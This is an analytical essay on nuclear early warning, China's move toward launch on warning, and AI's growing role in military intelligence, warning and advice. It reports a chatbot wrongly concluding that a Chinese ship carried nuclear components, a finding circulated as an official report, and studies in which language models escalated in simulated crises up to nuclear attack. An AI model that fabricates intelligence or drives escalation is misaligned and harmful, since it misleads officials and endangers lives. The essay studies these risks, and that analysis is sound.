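The two governments have little experience of talking to each other in a crisis. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link, but it works only if both sides agree to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

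### A larger arsenal

In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that China's stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and would pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the Pentagon found slower production than in earlier years. The Pentagon has not repeated its 2022 forecast of about 1,500 warheads by 2035. By Zhang's figures, China's stockpile has grown from 290 warheads to 620 in seven years, or about 47 a year. It would have to grow by about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. Even so, Korda considers the 1,000-warhead forecast increasingly plausible. Mark Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, warns that the Pentagon has a bad record of judging this growth.

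Most of the new missiles are ICBMs. Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos in three desert fields, and the Pentagon thinks it has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, though the Pentagon may have other intelligence. When reporters asked about the silos, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman did not address the details and accused Washington of creating a "pretext" to upgrade US forces, according to The Edge Singapore.

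A missile in a silo may not have a warhead on it. Kristensen (2026) estimates, though with considerable uncertainty, that in January 2026 China had about 34 warheads on all its missiles, including any at sea. If that estimate and the Pentagon's are both right, China could not use most of the missiles in the new silos for a rapid nuclear launch.

Even empty silos offer some protection, because an attacker who cannot tell which ones hold missiles has to target them all. At two warheads each, 320 silos would absorb 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed. But the silos cannot move, so the more of its force China puts in them, the more it could lose by waiting until after an attack to launch.

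American officials have called China's nuclear build-up a "strategic breakout" and suspect that China wants parity with the United States, or the means to coerce its neighbours. Zhang, who draws on Chinese-language sources, thinks China still aims for a reliable ability to strike back. On his account, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011 and concluded that a small force might not survive American counterforce weapons and missile defences. They then decided in 2015 and 2016 how large the new force would be. If he is right, American projects such as Golden Dome will lead China to build an even larger force.

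### Early warning counterstrike

The Pentagon says China is also developing a form of launch on warning called an "early warning counterstrike", a term from Chinese military writing. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, described launching a rapid counterattack after "truly ascertaining" that an enemy had fired nuclear missiles but before they exploded. According to *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025), the 2020 edition drops this passage but calls for a relatively high state of alert in ordinary times.

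The Pentagon says that China's infrared satellites can detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. China describes the satellites as communications satellites. It has also built large radars at five or more sites, from Xinjiang in the west to Zhejiang on the coast. In 2019 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was helping with the warning system. Baev (2026) finds that this cooperation does not include joint work on warheads or missiles.

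Chinese missile units now practise for an early warning counterstrike. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that they were holding "high alert duty" drills and that some were at heightened readiness. In December 2024 they fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, which *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) lists as evidence of this training.

Analysts differ on how far China has moved toward launch on warning. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China has all the elements of a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but does not appear to have adopted one. Cheng thinks it is probably in the process of doing so. The disagreement may be about whether China keeps warheads mounted on some of its missiles, since satellites, radars and drills make a rapid launch possible only if it does.

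Chinese sources also disagree about whether launching on warning would break the country's no-first-use pledge. The 2013 textbook says it would not, because the enemy would already have fired. But Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said it would, and called on all nuclear powers to give up the practice. Under the textbook's view, a false alarm could lead Chinese leaders to use nuclear weapons first while believing they were keeping the pledge.

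### Minutes in place of hours

The Pentagon's figures allow a rough estimate of the time Chinese leaders would have. The table assumes the alert arrives four minutes after launch in both cases. It uses Blair's estimates of missile flight times and of the five minutes between an order and the last silo launch, since nobody outside China knows the Chinese figures.

| | ICBM from the United States | Submarine missile from close in |
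|---|---|---|
| Alert reaches the command centre | minute 4 | minute 4 |
| Last moment to give the order | minute 25 | minute 10 |
| First warheads land | minute 30 | minute 15 |
| **Time to assess, reach the leaders and decide** | **21 minutes** | **6 minutes** |

Waiting for radar confirmation would leave China less time to respond to an ICBM attack. If Chinese radars, like the Soviet ones of 1983, can detect an ICBM only in the last 15 minutes of its flight, ten minutes would remain after confirmation. Hans Kristensen, whom Cheng quotes, expects leaders to have only a couple of minutes to deliberate. Xi Jinping would probably have to make the decision himself. Cheng thinks Xi's centralised rule and purges of the missile force make him unlikely to delegate it.

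Warning systems have often failed when new, as the Thule radar, NORAD's 427M computers and the Soviet Oko satellites did. China's system is also fairly new, and its officers have no known history of serious false alarms to learn from, though they may have had some in secret, as Soviet officers did.

Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree would help guard against false alarms, but it is unclear whether China has such a rule. The Pentagon says China's radars can probably corroborate its satellites, which Korda reads as a sign that China is copying American and Russian practice. Richter and Tom (2026) doubt this in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*. They found Chinese military researchers working on software that merges data from many sensors into a single assessment, which could hide disagreements between the sensors.

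For example, suppose the odds of an attack during a crisis are 1 to 100. A satellite then reports a signal that is 10,000 times as likely during an attack as without one, while the radar detects nothing, which is ten times as likely without an attack as during one. Together, these readings multiply the odds by 1,000, to 10 to 1, so the software reports a 91 per cent chance of attack. An officer following a two-sensor rule would treat the warning as unconfirmed. The software's arithmetic is correct, but its result depends heavily on the figure of 10,000, which nobody can measure for a new satellite.

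Richter and Tom rely mostly on technical journals, and an engineer's paper on merging data does not show what a commander would require before a launch. But their other evidence supports the same conclusion. They cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing a real attack. They also report that the head of a missile-force research office earned praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

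A country with a small nuclear force has reason to worry about missing an attack, because one strike could destroy most of its weapons. In Schelling's model, though, a government with that fear makes its warning system more sensitive and gets more false alarms. Several Chinese analysts hope AI will remove this trade-off by telling real alarms from false ones and giving leaders more time. That could work for known causes of error, such as the infrared sources that researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have catalogued, but is less likely to work for causes nobody has seen before, which new systems tend to produce.

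Chinese writers have also warned about automation. In 2021, an expert in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to build automatic retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have such a system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is modest evidence, because a military would be unlikely to advertise such a project. The finding also leaves out AI used for warning, which could influence a decision without making it.

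### A war over Taiwan

The United States and China are most likely to face these problems during a war over Taiwan. Suppose China has landed troops on the island, the United States has intervened, and both sides are using only conventional weapons. China fires DF-26 missiles at ships and at the American base on Guam. Crews can switch a DF-26 between conventional and nuclear warheads in the field. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that China had about 216 DF-26 launchers and that half of them had a nuclear role. American forces trying to protect Guam would attack any launcher they found. If they destroyed 80 at random, about 40 would belong to China's nuclear force.

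The same thing could happen at sea and in the air. An American submarine hunting vessels that threaten its fleet might sink a Chinese submarine carrying nuclear missiles. American pilots would want to destroy the radars that track them. The 2020 Chinese textbook treats detecting stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles as parts of one task, strategic early warning, so an attack on air defences might also remove some of China's warning of a nuclear strike. Each attack would have an ordinary military purpose, but officers in Beijing would see China lose nuclear launchers, a missile submarine and warning radars in the same week.

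Americans could misread Chinese actions too. The Pentagon now lists a conventional version of the DF-27, a missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 km that can reach part of the United States. An infrared satellite cannot show whether its warhead is conventional or nuclear. In September 2024 China fired an ICBM about 11,000 km into the Pacific, and the Pentagon believes this helped train crews to launch missiles into the open ocean as nuclear warnings during a crisis. American officers would have to decide within minutes whether such a launch was only a warning.

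The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that a conventional campaign like this could lead Beijing to use nuclear weapons. The danger would be greatest if Chinese leaders saw their nuclear force shrinking and believed that the United States had adopted larger aims, such as disarming them or overthrowing the regime. James Acton, in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), examined satellites, radars and communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A country that lost them might think a nuclear attack was coming, even if its enemy only wanted to win the conventional battle.

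Other scholars expect Beijing to refrain from using nuclear weapons first. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) that Chinese strategists doubted anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, which gave leaders a strong reason not to start one. ChinaTalk's *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, an interview with Cunningham, discusses other ways China could put pressure on an enemy, including cyberattacks. First use would also be unlikely to benefit the weaker side. Song Minghang, a Chinese graduate student whose thesis Cheng cites, analysed a hypothetical Chinese first strike on the United States and found that missile defences would stop all but a few warheads. Song also conceded that any country facing destruction would abandon its doctrine.

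A Chinese military text from 2004 listed situations in which China could make nuclear threats by "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", including conventional attacks on nuclear facilities and major cities. Gregory Kulacki, an American analyst, thinks this may have been a bluff to deter such attacks. The evidence for Chinese restraint has also weakened somewhat since then. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing warheads below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and some Chinese authors now write as though a limited nuclear war might stay limited.

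Wargames do not settle the question. The Republic of Agora (2024) republished a wargame study of a US-China war set in 2028. Its designers ran the game 15 times, varying China's nuclear posture and US forces' permission to strike mainland China, but did not try to estimate how likely nuclear use was.

The evidence for restraint is good, but it mostly concerns a deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons first. It is less relevant to a leader who mistakenly thinks the enemy has already launched an attack. When China planned to ride out an attack, losing a radar had little effect on its ability to retaliate. If China comes to depend on launching before warheads land, the same loss could make its leaders fear that they have only minutes left. The early warning counterstrike therefore strengthens Acton's argument, even if Chinese leaders are as cautious as Cunningham and Fravel found them.

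### Finding launchers and submarines

China also protects its missiles by moving them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that China has about 28 mobile launchers for its DF-41 ICBM, as well as launchers for other types. To destroy one, an attacker must find it and track it until a weapon arrives. AI could help with both by sorting images, radio signals and radar data much faster than human analysts can.

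Mobile launchers are hard to hit because they can move while a missile is in flight. A launcher driving at 40 km an hour can travel 20 km in the half hour an ICBM takes to arrive, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. A drone already circling five minutes away would have to search only about 35 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would shrink both areas, but the drone would keep its advantage. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that conventional weapons like this could replace some of the nuclear weapons the United States now reserves for mobile launchers, and might eventually allow a smaller arsenal. China could lose its nuclear force to such weapons without a nuclear attack. It would then have to choose between breaking its no-first-use pledge and accepting the loss, an objection that Chinese critics of the pledge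 already raise.

Experts disagree more sharply about submarines. Vaddi does not think AI is close to making the oceans transparent. Chris McGuire, who worked with him in government, said that with the sensors now coming, it seemed infeasible to hide something hundreds of feet long, and that nobody should bet on doing so even for the next five to ten years. Missile range is a particular problem for China's submarines. In July 2026 China tested what was probably a JL-2 submarine missile to its full range of more than 7,200 km. Kristensen and colleagues note that from waters near China, a missile with this range would reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the rest of the United States. The Pentagon thinks the longer-range JL-3 has already replaced the JL-2 on patrol. Longer-range missiles let submarines stay closer to home, where the Chinese navy can protect them, but an enemy would also know where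 to look.

How well surveillance must work depends on what the attacker wants. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is that probability raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% |
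| 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that destroys nine launchers in ten is almost certain to face retaliation. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying all of them if there are 100, and a 5 per cent chance if there are 300. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, argues more generally that an attacker can never rule out retaliation, however good its AI. But missile defences might stop one or two surviving missiles, and a surviving launcher is useless if no order reaches it.

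The assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others' is weak. All the launchers might use the same camouflage or radio, so a method that finds one may find nearly all, and a decoy that fools the software once may fool it everywhere. Suppose the surveillance has a 90 per cent chance of working. If it works, the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99; if it fails, the probability is 0.09. The average is still 0.90 and the expected number of survivors is still ten, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 per cent to about 33 per cent. There is also a 10 per cent chance that about 91 survive.

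So the same technology can frighten both sides. The defender sees a one in three chance of losing everything, and the attacker sees a one in ten chance of facing almost the whole force. Neither can test the surveillance beforehand against an enemy who is trying to hide in wartime, and the defender also does not know what the attacker's tests have shown. If Beijing cannot tell whether the American figure is 0.90 or 0.99, it may prepare for the higher figure years before the United States reaches it. Sethi quotes a 2018 RAND report's warning that AI may destabilise because "it works just well enough to feed uncertainty". The defender could protect itself by sending launchers out early in a crisis, arming more missiles in peacetime or launching on warning, but each of these would add to the risk of a mistaken launch, and the capability they guard against may not exist.

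### What China means by strategic stability

China has long accepted a deterrent that might fail. It has relied on what the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang called first-strike uncertainty, the idea that an enemy will hold back if it cannot be sure of destroying every missile. The force in the first row of the table comfortably meets that standard, but an American planner used to counting hundreds of surviving warheads would call it dangerously weak.

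This helps explain why the two governments judge the build-up so differently. Li Bin, another Chinese arms control scholar, argues that China's ability to retaliate is growing but still limited. He thinks China is strengthening its deterrent because it believes American decision-makers are undermining strategic stability. China said in its 2025 white paper on arms control that its nuclear forces help to safeguard "overall global strategic stability". The US government sees the silos and the higher alert level as the destabilising change. Both positions fit Schelling's theory, because more survivable Chinese forces reduce the American advantage from striking first, while a faster launch posture makes a false alarm more dangerous.

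Tong Zhao, a Chinese scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, questions in a 2024 Carnegie study whether China remains committed to the limited goal of nuclear stability with the United States now that it wants a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". He also doubts that Chinese nuclear experts have much influence on Xi. If he is right, their confidence that nuclear war can be avoided and their warnings about false alarms may not reach Xi, who would make the decision.

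The Pentagon reports that China has no interest in arms control talks, including talks on a system for giving notice of missile launches. A weaker country has some reason to keep details of its forces secret, since they could help an enemy find those forces, but notice of a test launch reveals little that would help. China has also exchanged such notices with Russia under an agreement signed in 2009.

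## Since 2017: AI in warning, intelligence and advice

In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which uses computer vision to pick out objects in images for intelligence analysts. AI has since spread through American intelligence work and conventional war planning, but much less through nuclear command. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat". They were revisiting their argument from two years earlier that bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks.

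American commanders want to use more AI. General Anthony Cotton, who then headed Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that it "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making". (ML is machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples.) He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan, who quotes this testimony, found no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But AI can still influence a decision from outside those systems. The boundary is also blurred, because many ordinary military networks feed information into nuclear command systems, of which the US Air Force alone owns more than 100.

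Outsiders know much less about Russia and China. The Russian evidence in Horowitz (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, mostly concerns uncrewed weapons, such as the Poseidon underwater drone, and includes little on whether Russia uses AI for warning or advice. Chinese technical papers and procurement notices provide more evidence, but of what researchers and officers want rather than what they have deployed.

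### Reading and combining sensor data

Agahi writes that AI could improve how American warning systems process, verify and present their data. Horowitz argues that recognising a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think. He suggests that the extra minutes would allow more of the slow, deliberate judgement that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes from quick intuition.

The main technical difficulty is that nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the software on simulations. It might miss a real attack that differed from the simulations, or mistake a harmless event that resembled them for an attack. In November 1979, test software put a realistic simulated attack on NORAD's live screens. Software trained on simulated attacks might have rated it almost certainly real. An enemy could also feed the system false signals. If commanders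 trusted the system enough to cut the number of watch officers, there might be nobody in Petrov's position to overrule it.

Combining information from different sources can prevent errors as well as cause them. In late February 2026, during the war with Iran, an American missile strike on an Iranian school killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators found two main failures: someone had missed an analyst's note that the target was a school, and the military's computer systems did not share information. Software that searched all the systems might have found the note. Software that matched radar tracks against launch notices might also have helped the Russian crew that detected a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

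China's military is building a "network information system" to combine data from its land, sea, air, space and cyber units, according to AI Frontiers. Chinese researchers are also working on merging readings from warning sensors, which could hide disagreements between the sensors.

### Summarising intelligence

Language models have spread fastest in this kind of work, at least in the United States. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available information. The Air Force paid for a trial version of a chatbot that answers questions about surveillance imagery, according to 404 Media's *The Air Force Bought a Surveillance-Focused AI Chatbot*. The Pentagon has also launched GenAI.mil, a language model for military personnel (Wilkins,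 *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI*).

In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy to give the department's three million staff leading AI models, at all levels of classification (The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*). An unnamed official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release.

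Chinese private companies have used AI on satellite images and public data to reveal American military movements during the Iran war, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026). Chinese military officers could read what the companies published, but this does not show that China's military uses the same methods.

A good summary lets an analyst cover far more material, and linking every claim to its source makes the summary easier to check. The KGB's reports on Western war preparations usually lacked such links. But a language model can invent a detail or leave out an analyst's doubts, and the text will read just as smoothly. Shanahan considered these models too unreliable for intelligence analysis that informs nuclear decisions. He wanted American leaders to require disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear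 planning.

### Predicting an adversary and proposing options

In *AI in the nuclear fight?*, Peters (2026) suggests that AI could help people understand how a conflict might escalate, but insists that a computer must not decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The KGB's RYAN model was an early attempt at this kind of prediction. A modern system could take in more information and update its forecasts faster, but it would have no additional nuclear wars to learn from.

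An AI warning system would also face opponents trying to mislead it. AI Frontiers describes recent Chinese wargames that prepare for battles in which each side's AI systems try to distort what the other side's systems perceive. Shanahan warns that an adversary could use fake recordings of leaders, or disinformation written by a language model, to manipulate the indicators that analysts watch for signs of war. A leader might then receive a forecast of attack based on evidence planted by the enemy or a third party.

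The firmest evidence of AI being used to propose military options comes from conventional warfare. Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon used AI to support planning and intelligence analysis for its operations in Iran. China's military wants decision aids for rapid attacks on an enemy's "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and hitting it. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

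Such a tool could help in a nuclear crisis by suggesting a response short of nuclear use that tired advisers had overlooked. It could also narrow the discussion too early. AI Frontiers points out that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis and later dropped them. The tool's effect depends largely on what it tends to recommend, and researchers have begun to study this by testing language models in simulated crises.

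An advisory tool would probably matter less in the last minutes before a launch than in the days before, when a president's advisers would have time to consult it about whether to raise alert levels or disperse forces. Those choices affect how an opponent interprets the next warning.

### Routing and protecting communications

Scharre and Depp mention one use of AI inside the American nuclear command system, cybersecurity. This is useful because an intruder who could block or forge a launch order would threaten the country's ability to retaliate. Software could also reroute an order after an attack destroyed some communication links, which would reduce the fear of decapitation that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter.

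Such a security program could still contribute to a false warning, although it seems safer than the other tools because it does not assess attacks or recommend launches. Faulty communications equipment has caused false alarms before, as in June 1980. A program that wrongly cut off a radar's data link would create a different problem, since NORAD was once prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor in a crisis as a sign of attack.

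The risk grows if the software can act by itself. Shanahan is particularly worried about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several systems with little supervision. He expects enforcing limits on an agent to be much harder than directing it towards a task. An error in one system could also spread to others before anyone noticed.

### Too much trust and too little

In all these uses except automatic rerouting, a person can still reject the software's output, but automation bias makes them less likely to do so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. Horowitz attributes the shootdowns to false confidence in the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

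Experiments have found the same tendency in less dangerous settings. Horowitz cites work by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who gave some participants in a monitoring task a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those participants did worse than people without the aid. They missed events the aid had not flagged and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely reliable instruments.

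Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to this bias by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz compares the result to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their understanding.

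The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the result may not apply to warning officers, who train constantly. It is more relevant to a programme that gives chatbots to three million people, many of whom will know a little about AI and trust it too much as a result.

Automation bias can cancel out an improvement in warning software. Suppose a program wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 days and a sceptical officer catches 90 per cent of these false alarms.

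| | Software reports a false attack | Officer catches | False reports that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, sceptical officer | 1 day in 1,000 | 90% | 1 day in 10,000 |
| New software, sceptical officer | 1 day in 10,000 | 90% | 1 day in 100,000 |
| New software, trusting officer | 1 day in 10,000 | 0% | 1 day in 10,000 |

The new software is ten times as reliable, but if the officer stops checking it, the risk is the same as before. In practice he would probably still catch some errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot because better software would already have removed the obvious ones.

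Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to pass through three stages. At first people overestimate how well it works, and automation bias is at its worst. After some accidents and disappointments, they trust it less than they should, even though it has improved. He gives the example of soldiers who preferred air support from crewed planes to support from drones with identical capabilities. Eventually, experience brings their expectations into line with its performance.

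Horowitz reconciles the optimists with the pessimists by suggesting that the same warning software could make leaders reckless in its early years and help them avoid mistakes later. Distrust is also risky, since officers might ignore a program that correctly identified a false alarm. But he thinks a small amount of unjustified doubt could be useful in missile warning, as a guard against automation bias. Soviet operators' low opinion of their own equipment seems to have had this effect.

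Nuclear warning offers few chances to learn from an AI system's errors, whereas a company that uses a chatbot for customer service finds out about its errors every day. Warning crews assess launches nearly every day, but almost all are tests or space flights, so the software could build up an excellent record without ever being used to assess a possible attack.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

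In September 2026, CNN reported an episode that began with a chatbot's mistake about a ship's cargo. The story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relies on four unnamed sources. The episode did not involve a missile warning or any threat to use nuclear weapons, but it shows how a software error can reach armed forces on the move.

During the war with Iran that spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which details CNN's findings, the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. It is unclear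 whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard official intelligence report, and circulated it.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes a CNN story in which two of the sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board and two said military planes were in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, found the mistake, and called the operation off.

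One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The claim about war is the source's judgement, since China might have responded to a boarding with force or only with a protest. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to a separate request for comment.

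If the account is right, several checks failed. The analyst did not catch the chatbot's error before passing it on. The people who received the report evidently did not know that AI had shaped it, a danger Shanahan had pointed out in September 2025. The military then sent up aircraft before anyone tested the central claim.

The official format made the error more convincing without adding any evidence. Suppose officials initially believed that one in 100 ships like this one carried nuclear components. If they thought a finished intelligence report was 50 times as likely when the claim was true as when it was false, the report would raise their estimate to about 34 per cent. If they knew the report rested on a chatbot's guess, and thought such a guess was only twice as likely when the claim was true, their estimate would rise to only about 2 per cent.

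The episode ended safely because officials asked where the claim came from while they could still stop. The planes could turn back, like the bombers that took off on false alarms in the 1950s. A merchant ship also moves slowly, so the boarding party could have waited another hour without disaster. A president deciding whether to launch silo missiles could not recall them after launch and could not safely wait an hour to check the warning.

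Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, takes the episode as evidence that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. People made every decision, and they nearly made the wrong one because of the software's output. But people also caught the mistake, and a single incident does not show that AI-assisted reports are wrong more often than others. Reports produced without AI can also be wrong, as when the American government wrongly claimed before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that the country had weapons of mass destruction.

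### Would a military automate nuclear decisions?

AI Frontiers argues that militaries have little reason to give AI a role in deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Militaries adopt AI to save money, time or staff, or to do things they now do badly, such as finding hidden drones and hitting them before they move. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are for large targets that planners have mostly chosen in advance. Leaders also do not want to give up the most important decision of their lives, and an elected politician who proposed doing so would probably lose office.

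This is persuasive about launch authority, but less so about advice and intelligence. Some nuclear targets move, including Russia's and China's truck-mounted missiles, and finding them is the kind of task militaries want AI to do. AI Frontiers also doubts that leaders would follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. But in the case of the Chinese ship, officials did not have to defer to a machine, because they believed they were reading a human analyst's report.

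Horowitz, who worked on new military capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, agrees that militaries have strong reasons for caution. They want weapons that work, they test them strictly, and they like to keep control of them. But he thinks a government's caution depends on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of an attack might accept a faster but less reliable warning system, while a state that is sure it could retaliate has little to gain from one.

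Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks. In 2016 the general in charge of the Air Force's bombers and silo missiles said that the new B-21 bomber would have a crew because he liked "the man in the loop". Russia, which considers itself weaker in conventional forces, has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation even more tempting.

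China is a harder case for this theory. Its growing arsenal should make it more confident and therefore more careful, but it is also moving towards launching on warning, which makes it more dependent on the speed of its sensors and software. The theory also implies that American tools for tracking Chinese launchers could encourage the automation that Washington fears. Schelling similarly concluded that each side benefits when the other's weapons are safe from attack.

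Horowitz and AI Frontiers disagree most about authoritarian governments. AI Frontiers expects dictators to be even less willing than elected leaders to hand over consequential decisions. Horowitz points out that dictators also distrust their own soldiers, and might use algorithms to reduce the number of people who could disobey an order. A ruler could do both, by keeping the decision for himself and replacing the officers below him with software. A human would still formally be in control, but no officer like Petrov would be left to question a false warning.

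It is also uncertain how much militaries will test AI before they rely on it. Horowitz treats strict testing as an obstacle to careless adoption. That obstacle may remain high for missile warning, but the integration of a Gemini model within four days of its release suggests that it is low for ordinary office and intelligence work, including the kind that produced the false report on the Chinese ship.

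### Faster conventional war

AI could shorten the time a government has for nuclear decisions even if that government keeps AI out of its nuclear forces. Horowitz describes how, if both sides use AI to find targets and coordinate attacks, a country could fear losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation as a precaution. Time pressure also pushes people towards intuitive judgements and makes them more likely to accept a machine's output.

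In the first four weeks of the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, an average of more than 350 a day, or about one every four minutes. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the war does not show how a nuclear-armed government would react to such an assault.

Horowitz also gives the counterargument that nuclear war plans already assume a conventional war may go badly and fast, so a quick defeat would not necessarily surprise leaders or undermine deterrence. He accepts that this argument is weaker where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, because a purely conventional attack could then damage both.

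AI Frontiers emphasises a different source of time pressure, the hypersonic glide weapons that Russia, China and the United States are developing. It says these weapons use AI to steer around sensors and defences, and could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That estimate seems too pessimistic for a long-range glider such as Avangard, which mainly delays confirmation by radar. A leader who waited for radar to confirm a satellite warning would lose that time. Relying on satellites alone would preserve it but increase the risk of acting on a false alarm.

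The pace of conventional attack could matter most in a war over Taiwan. In the earlier example, American forces defending Guam destroyed 80 Chinese DF-26 launchers, about half of which had a nuclear role. Mobile launchers are much harder to find than most of the targets in Iran, but if AI allowed American forces to attack them at the rate of the Iran strikes, all 80 would be destroyed in less than six hours. Officers in Beijing would have to judge within that time whether the United States was defending Guam or trying to eliminate China's nuclear forces.

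## Since 2024: language models in simulated nuclear crises

A language model that advises a government could make a crisis more dangerous if it proposes threats more readily than human advisers would. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five language models as military planners in a simulated conflict. There is no public record of a leader consulting one in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers test commercial models in simulated crises and record what they choose.

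In some studies the model plays an adviser, and in others a national leader. Kenneth Payne of King's College London took the second approach in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He accepts that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but defends such games as a way to learn how the models reason and as a cheap substitute for wargames with people.

Researchers can use a simulation to test whether a model's choices change with the wording of a question, the country it advises or the time left before a deadline. The results depend on rules the researchers wrote, so they cannot show how often a real crisis would end in nuclear use. The simulation also leaves out the official who reads the advice and may trust it too much or too little.

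### Two studies from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran a wargame among eight fictional countries. In each game, one language model played all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament and trade talks to a full nuclear attack. A separate model then summarised the consequences. The researchers tested five models, running ten games with each model from each of three starting points: an invasion, a cyberattack and no prior incident.

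Each action received a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated early in the game, and none de-escalated significantly later. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the neutral scenario. Most models' scores were also higher at the end than at the start, but usually by too little to rule out chance. One nuclear attack outweighs 29 de-escalating actions, so a few severe choices could produce a high score.

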